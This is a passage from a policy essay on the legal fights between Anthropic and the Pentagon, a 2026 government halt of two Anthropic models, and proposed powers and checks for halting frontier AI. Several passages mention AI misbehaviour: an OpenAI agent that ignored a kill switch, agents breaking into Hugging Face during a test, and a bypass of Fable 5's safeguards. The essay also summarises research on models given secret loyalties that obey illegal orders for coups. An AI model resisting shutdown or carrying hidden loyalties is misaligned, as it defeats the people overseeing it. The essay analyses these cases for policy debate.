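Her finding is convincing for the government-wide ban and for Hegseth's order to contractors, which went far beyond any military need. It is less certain for the exclusion from national security systems. Hegseth had threatened a designation at the private meeting on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, and had tied the threat to the contract clause. But newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, so publicity may still have played a part.

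Judge Lin ruled that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to a warning and a chance to respond. Given that chance, the company could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that Anthropic had access to installed models. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his six identical letters to congressional committees named none.

The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But when Judge Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to silence criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, the government's lawyer would not say yes or no.

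### The ruling in Washington

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation under section 4713. They read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", and reasoned that Anthropic controls what Claude does by training it to refuse some tasks. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted from Anthropic's later petition in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

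The majority's practical argument is better than its linguistic one. If a soldier's software refuses an order, the soldier is in the same danger whether the programmer intended sabotage or acted on principle. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude had also rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic helped to fix the problem, and the Pentagon's version was different, but officials could reasonably worry about where else Claude might refuse.

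The majority's reading of "manipulate" is harder to accept. The word ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and the manipulation must be done "so as to" surveil, deny, disrupt or similarly interfere with a product. That sounds like an attack on the product rather than an openly disclosed part of its design. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. Under the majority's reading, every developer of frontier models manipulates them, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

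The government lost its claim about installed models, but this did not harm its case here. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that Anthropic can train Claude and, in theory, supply updates. The Pentagon tests each new model, which reduces this risk but cannot remove it, because nobody can test every order a soldier might give.

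The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, since only section 3252 mentions an adversary, but their views of the Pentagon's motive are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day in the same dispute, and Judge Lin found that speech had been a substantial reason for the one in her case.

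The majority also decided that Anthropic had a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards. Mondaq reports that the majority treated the Pentagon's failure to give notice beforehand as a harmless error, since hearing from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's mind. This makes some sense, because nobody disputed that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse tasks or that it had rejected the clause. But the reasoning benefits officials who have already made up their minds, and suppliers need the most protection from those officials.

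Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and Anthropic cites her dissent in asking for the case to be heard again.

### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case. It complained that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

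In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a thin basis for a prediction. By early December the court had not announced a decision.

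Both rulings are in effect for now. Judge Lin's permanent injunction blocks the section 3252 designation and the agencies' actions to enforce the wider ban, but the Pentagon may still exclude Anthropic under section 4713. The government's appeal against her March order had been waiting for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

### Declining, excluding, punishing and compelling

The Pentagon is free to decline Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere. Amodei accepted this throughout, and Judge Lin's injunction does not require anyone to buy Claude. But the Constitution limits this freedom by giving contractors some protection from retaliation for criticising the government. The Supreme Court held this in 1996, when it ruled for Keen Umbehr, a rubbish collector in Kansas who said his county had ended his contract because he criticised its commissioners.

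Excluding a supplier also affects other companies. A contractor building targeting software for the Pentagon cannot use Claude in it if the Pentagon applies the order to that contract. The Pentagon has a good reason to want this power, because otherwise it could reject Claude and still receive it inside another company's product. The D.C. Circuit's ruling allows this kind of exclusion. According to Mondaq, the ban covers work on the affected contract, so the contractor can generally keep using Claude for unrelated business.

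Hegseth's order of 27 February was closer to *punishing* Anthropic. Anthropic would have lost customers who had nothing to do with the military, and the government could not name a law that authorised the order. Judge Lin also took the publicity around the order as evidence that officials wanted to frighten other companies. They had some success, as more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

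*Compelling* Anthropic would have gone further, because the company could not have escaped by giving up the Pentagon's business. Neither court had to decide whether the government can compel a supplier in this way. Luckey's and Thompson's arguments for the authority of elected leaders support declining a supplier and often excluding one, but justifying punishment or compulsion would take much more argument. A duty to serve every lawful use, which some supporters of common carriage want, would give compulsion a clearer legal basis, but Congress has not passed one.

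Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the Pentagon or turn down its business, but that a supplier the military relies on creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to end the contract, but it does not explain why the Treasury and the housing regulator also had to stop using Claude.

### The aircraft maker and the air force

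Defenders of the Pentagon sometimes say that an aircraft maker does not tell the air force how to fly. This is a good argument against a supplier that wants to approve missions. If Michael is right that officers would have had to call Anthropic in real time, the Pentagon was entitled to refuse. But Anthropic could not watch the Pentagon use Claude or switch it off, so once it had delivered a model, it was much like an aircraft maker in this respect.

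Aircraft makers give the air force a manual stating each aircraft's maximum speed and load, because their engineers know when a wing may fail. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is similar, but a commander may ignore the manual in an emergency and accept the risk, while ignoring the usage policy would breach a contract. A better arrangement would let the Pentagon's own testers decide when a model was reliable enough, after hearing Anthropic's warnings.

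The surveillance limit is more like selling transport planes on condition that nobody drops bombs from them. The air force could sensibly reject that condition and buy from someone else, but it would have no good reason to stop airlines from buying the manufacturer's passenger jets.

The comparison fails most clearly where the machine makes some of the decisions. Flight computers on Airbus airliners normally stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the plane stalls. If a manufacturer openly fitted the same protection to a military aircraft, it would be controlling how the aircraft operates, and the D.C. Circuit majority's definition of "manipulate" would seem to cover it. That definition is too broad because it puts such a manufacturer in the same category as a saboteur, even though the Pentagon would still have to show that excluding the aircraft was necessary and that no milder measure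 would be enough.

Claude resembles this aircraft more than an ordinary one, because its training determines some of what it will refuse to do. A commander therefore needs to know about those refusals before relying on Claude. Anthropic can list the tasks it has trained Claude to refuse, and the Pentagon can test for others. If the Pentagon finds the limits unacceptable, it can buy a different model.

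## Who can halt an AI model, and who checks the one who can

Less than four months after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, his Commerce Department used an export law to force Anthropic to switch off two of its models for everyone. This is the clearest case so far of a government halting a frontier model.

### The eighteen-day halt of June 2026

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to block every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had widely released Fable 5, a more restricted version of Mythos 5, only that week, according to AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). The company disabled both models for all customers rather than try to sort them by nationality.

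HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* explains that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, so the department did not have to publish a general rule first. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing that expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

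The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to an Anthropic statement that MLex (2026) published. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, something rival models would also do. It argued that the same standard would stop almost every new model in the industry. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports that the letter gave no detailed reason and that officials had described the problem only orally. So outsiders can't tell who was right. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

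Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the usual rules for court review of federal agencies, so Anthropic would have had to rely mainly on constitutional arguments if it had sued. It obeyed the order instead and got its models back, and no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

### Who can stop what

These were the main powers to stop a frontier model in early December 2026:

| Holder | Legal basis | What the holder can stop | How fast | Used on a leading model? |
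|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Ownership and contracts | Training, release and every copy it hosts | Minutes to hours | Yes, for example in OpenAI's pauses |
| US Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act | Access by foreign nationals, which in June meant all access | Hours | Yes, in June 2026 |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Its founding act of 1914 | A model built by unfair or deceptive means | Months or years | No, only on smaller systems |
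| European Commission | The EU's AI Act | Sale or release in the EU | Probably months | No known use |
| European privacy regulators | EU data protection law | Use of their residents' personal data | Days | Yes, by Italy in 2023 and 2025 |
| California and New York | State frontier-AI laws | Nothing directly, though they can seek fines | Not applicable | No |

The president might also use his wartime powers over communication lines to cut off a data centre, but nobody has tested that.

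The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to restrict it, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. But the AI Act mostly does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could not have used it to stop the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

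Italy's privacy regulator has acted faster under an older law. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it added privacy notices and an age check. The regulator also acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The New York legislature had passed a version that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office treats an Illinois law, SB 315, as closely related to these two. It lists the subjects of such laws as disclosure, outside audits and incident reports,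 none of which is a power to switch a model off.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It encourages companies to use internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent accidental intrusions and hire an outside auditor. Görgen reports that the auditor's findings go to an independent committee, which Mark Zuckerberg said was each company's own board.

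Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that ignored it would break no law. No public authority receives the audits or can punish anyone. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, promised "consequences" for violators without naming any. The audits could still have some effect, because shareholders can more easily sue directors who ignored a written warning. But the accord gave nobody a new power to halt a model. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord did not rule out later regulation.

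### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would create a general federal power to halt models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use in these steps:

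1. The secretary makes a preliminary judgement that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and issues a provisional order. The developer gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger leaves no time. The order lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary, or an officer the secretary picks, must decide within 30 days of the request, and the secretary has to justify the order.
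3. The secretary may then make a written finding and issue a final order for 90 days. It can be renewed repeatedly, with a new finding each time.
4. A federal court in Washington can review the final order and cancel it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Anyone who defies an order risks a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful offender could go to prison for ten years.

The word "imminent" limits the secretary's power less than it seems to. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill, 50 people or $1 billion. It defines an imminent one as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, that covers a risk that exists now even if the deaths could be years away.

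No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a secretary could halt a model for several weeks and let the order lapse without judicial review. The eighteen-day halt in June would have fitted easily within this period. The bill would still allow lawsuits claiming that the law itself, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. It is less clear that a company could argue before a final order that a particular provisional order punished it for its speech, though courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims.

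The bill restrains the president by making this procedure the only way for any federal official to halt a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who cited other grounds, such as export control, could argue that the restriction didn't apply.

Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to go to a judge before halting a model. It would also bar every other agency from halting one, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Standard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

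The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to halt an AI model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, yet the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that nobody outside the company can use. It would therefore probably not have covered the break-in.

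A fourth bill would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and that the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Officials therefore could not block a model by doing nothing.

None of these bills had become law by early December. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The July text would override stricter state laws. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep them, but a week later she had not published a new text. Unpassed bills expire with this Congress on 3 January.

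*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them.

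### Hosted models and released weights

Anthropic could disable Fable 5 quickly because all customer requests went to computers Anthropic controlled or rented. It cannot disable the Pentagon's installed copies of Claude this way, but the Pentagon can shut them down itself.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody knows who has them. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded them.

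A FRONTIER Act order would cover altered versions of a halted model and new models trained largely on its output. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It would probably not bind a student running a downloaded copy at home, and even if it did, officials would have to find the computer. The power to halt an open model is therefore useful mainly before release.

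Hosted systems may not always stop on command either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that failed to respond to a "kill switch", so somebody had to stop it by hand.

### The president's order to launch

People have worried for decades about leaving nuclear war to one person's judgement. An American president can order a launch without consulting advisers or getting anyone's agreement. An aide follows him with a briefcase of attack plans, and he carries a card of codes that prove who he is. Once officers have checked the codes, land-based missiles can launch within minutes.

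Nobody below the president can act alone. Two officers in a launch centre must turn their keys together, and normally a second centre has to do the same. Many weapons also have electronic locks that open only with a code from higher command. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. These measures prevent launches the president has not ordered, but they do not check the president himself. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

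Ted Lieu, who sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, has repeatedly introduced a bill to stop the president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorised their use. That bill would still let the president retaliate alone, since enemy missiles could arrive in half an hour. In 2018 the legal scholar Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts proposed a quicker check. The defence secretary would certify that a first-use order was genuine, and the attorney general that it was lawful. The president appoints both officials, but either could refuse. Opponents of such rules fear that enemies would doubt American resolve.

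Gibbons compares the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the position of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who also make decisions as individuals that could eventually harm millions of people. She notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's authority and that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide. She acknowledges that a president would be launching a weapon, whereas any harm from a chief executive's decision would come later, when other people misused the model.

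Her comparison fits the decision to release a model better than the decision to halt one. It also understates the formal checks on a chief executive. Directors can dismiss him, and at OpenAI a committee can stop a release. A president ordering a nuclear launch faces no similar check. But directors can only stop a decision if they learn of it in time, and a chief executive usually controls much of the information they receive.

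### Seizing power without helpers

A president needs officers to carry out a nuclear launch, even if they are not supposed to question the order, and dictators need helpers too. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this need. The fear that soldiers, officials and engineers will refuse to help now deters many attempts to seize power illegally. If AI could do their work, a very small group or even one person could succeed where such attempts used to fail.

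Reluctant subordinates can limit a leader's power, as they did in South Korea in December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but 190 lawmakers got inside and voted within hours to cancel the declaration. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it partly credited the outcome to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Drones that followed those orders exactly might have cleared the building.

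The Forethought paper describes several ways this could happen. An institution could use AI that obeys whoever is in charge, even when the orders are illegal. A developer could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally until the person secretly controlling it needed its help. Or a few people could keep the AI systems with the strongest abilities in hacking, planning and weapons design for themselves.

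A government already has an army and can order its soldiers to be replaced, while a company trains the models that the army will use. Either could hoard the best models. I would worry more about an alliance between a president and a chief executive than about either alone, since each could supply what the other lacked.

The power to halt models could help with such a plan. An official who suspended every frontier model except the government's own would give the government exclusive access to those abilities. The FRONTIER Act does not guard against this, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A company's chief executive could do something similar by disabling the public version of a model and keeping the internal one.

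The argument is less worrying if several companies and countries have comparable models, because a plotter's opponents would have capable AI too. It also depends on AI that can reliably replace armed people, and no country has enough armed robots to replace its army. But Yoon's plan failed at one building, where he had sent a few hundred soldiers, so a plotter might need machines only where people are most likely to refuse orders.

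The writers want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to check models for secret loyalties, and armed forces to buy from more than one supplier. The first proposal conflicts with the D.C. Circuit's recent ruling. If training Claude to refuse some tasks counts as manipulating it, training a model to refuse illegal orders could also put its developer on the Pentagon's exclusion list.

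### Ways to check the power to halt

*Joint consent* protects best against one reckless or corrupt person, as long as the people who must agree are independent of each other. The FRONTIER Act makes the commerce secretary consult an under secretary for AI security, but the secretary appoints that official and can ignore the advice. Under real joint consent, one stubborn or captured official could block an urgent halt, so it makes more sense to require it for releasing a dangerous model, or forcing a company to supply one, than for stopping one.

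Stopping a model can also cause harm, since hospitals and businesses may depend on it. *Judicial review* gives the company an independent hearing, but it takes time. Almost four weeks passed before Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. Judges may also hesitate to contradict officials who cite secret evidence about national security.

Under *automatic expiry*, an order lapses unless an official justifies it again. This works without a lawsuit, which is a great advantage for small companies and customers. But renewal can become a habit. U.S. presidents have renewed the 1979 national emergency over Iran for more than 45 years. Expiry also does little about short halts, and a developer could lose much of its lead in six weeks offline.

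Independent auditors make it harder for an official to invent a danger or for a company to hide one. Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, an auditor who finds an imminent risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But an auditor may have reason to please the developer or the department, because Anthropic's draft lets the developer pay its auditor and the FRONTIER Act lets the department revoke an auditor's licence. The FRONTIER Act also lets the secretary act without an auditor's finding. Requiring a finding for any order that lasts more than a few days would be a stronger check.

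Separating the power to stop AI models from the power to compel companies to supply them would prevent one kind of blackmail, in which an official with both powers threatens to halt a company's models unless it drops its usage restrictions. No public evidence shows that anybody did this to Anthropic in June, and Amazon's report offers another explanation. But the Commerce bureau that sent the June letter also administers much of the priority system for defence orders under the Defense Production Act. Moving one power to another department would achieve little, since the president can direct both departments. A law could instead let a regulator stop a model but require a court's approval before anyone compelled a company to supply one.

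### One emergency under two designs

Suppose an auditor discovers that a hosted model will help people order the parts of a deadly virus without alerting the companies that make DNA. Instructions are already circulating online. The developer thinks the auditor is wrong and refuses to disable the model. Assume each day the model stays up carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, or ten expected deaths a day.

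Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor calls the commerce secretary, who decides there is no time to warn the developer. The halt order takes effect when officials deliver it that evening. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers first have to prepare a case for a judge. If the judge rules on Monday evening, the model stays online for three extra days, which adds 30 expected deaths.

Now suppose the auditor has found nothing serious, but the developer has just criticised the president. The secretary issues the same order. The developer asks for a hearing on Saturday, and the secretary's own hearing officer takes the full 30 days to decide. The provisional order lapses a week later. By then the model has been offline for 38 days, and if the secretary never issues a final order, no judge reviews the decision. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays online unless the government convinces a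 judge.

The better design depends on how dangerous a day's delay is. If the daily risk were 1 in 100, waiting until Monday would cause an expected 3,000 deaths, and most people would accept some risk of political abuse to avoid that. Hardly anyone would accept the risk of abuse if the model could only find flaws that rival models also find, as Anthropic said of Fable 5 in June.

American surveillance law offers a possible compromise. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise the wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let officials halt a dangerous model immediately, and would limit a baseless halt to about a week unless a judge extended it. Even a week's halt could deprive millions of people of a chatbot they were consulting before an election.
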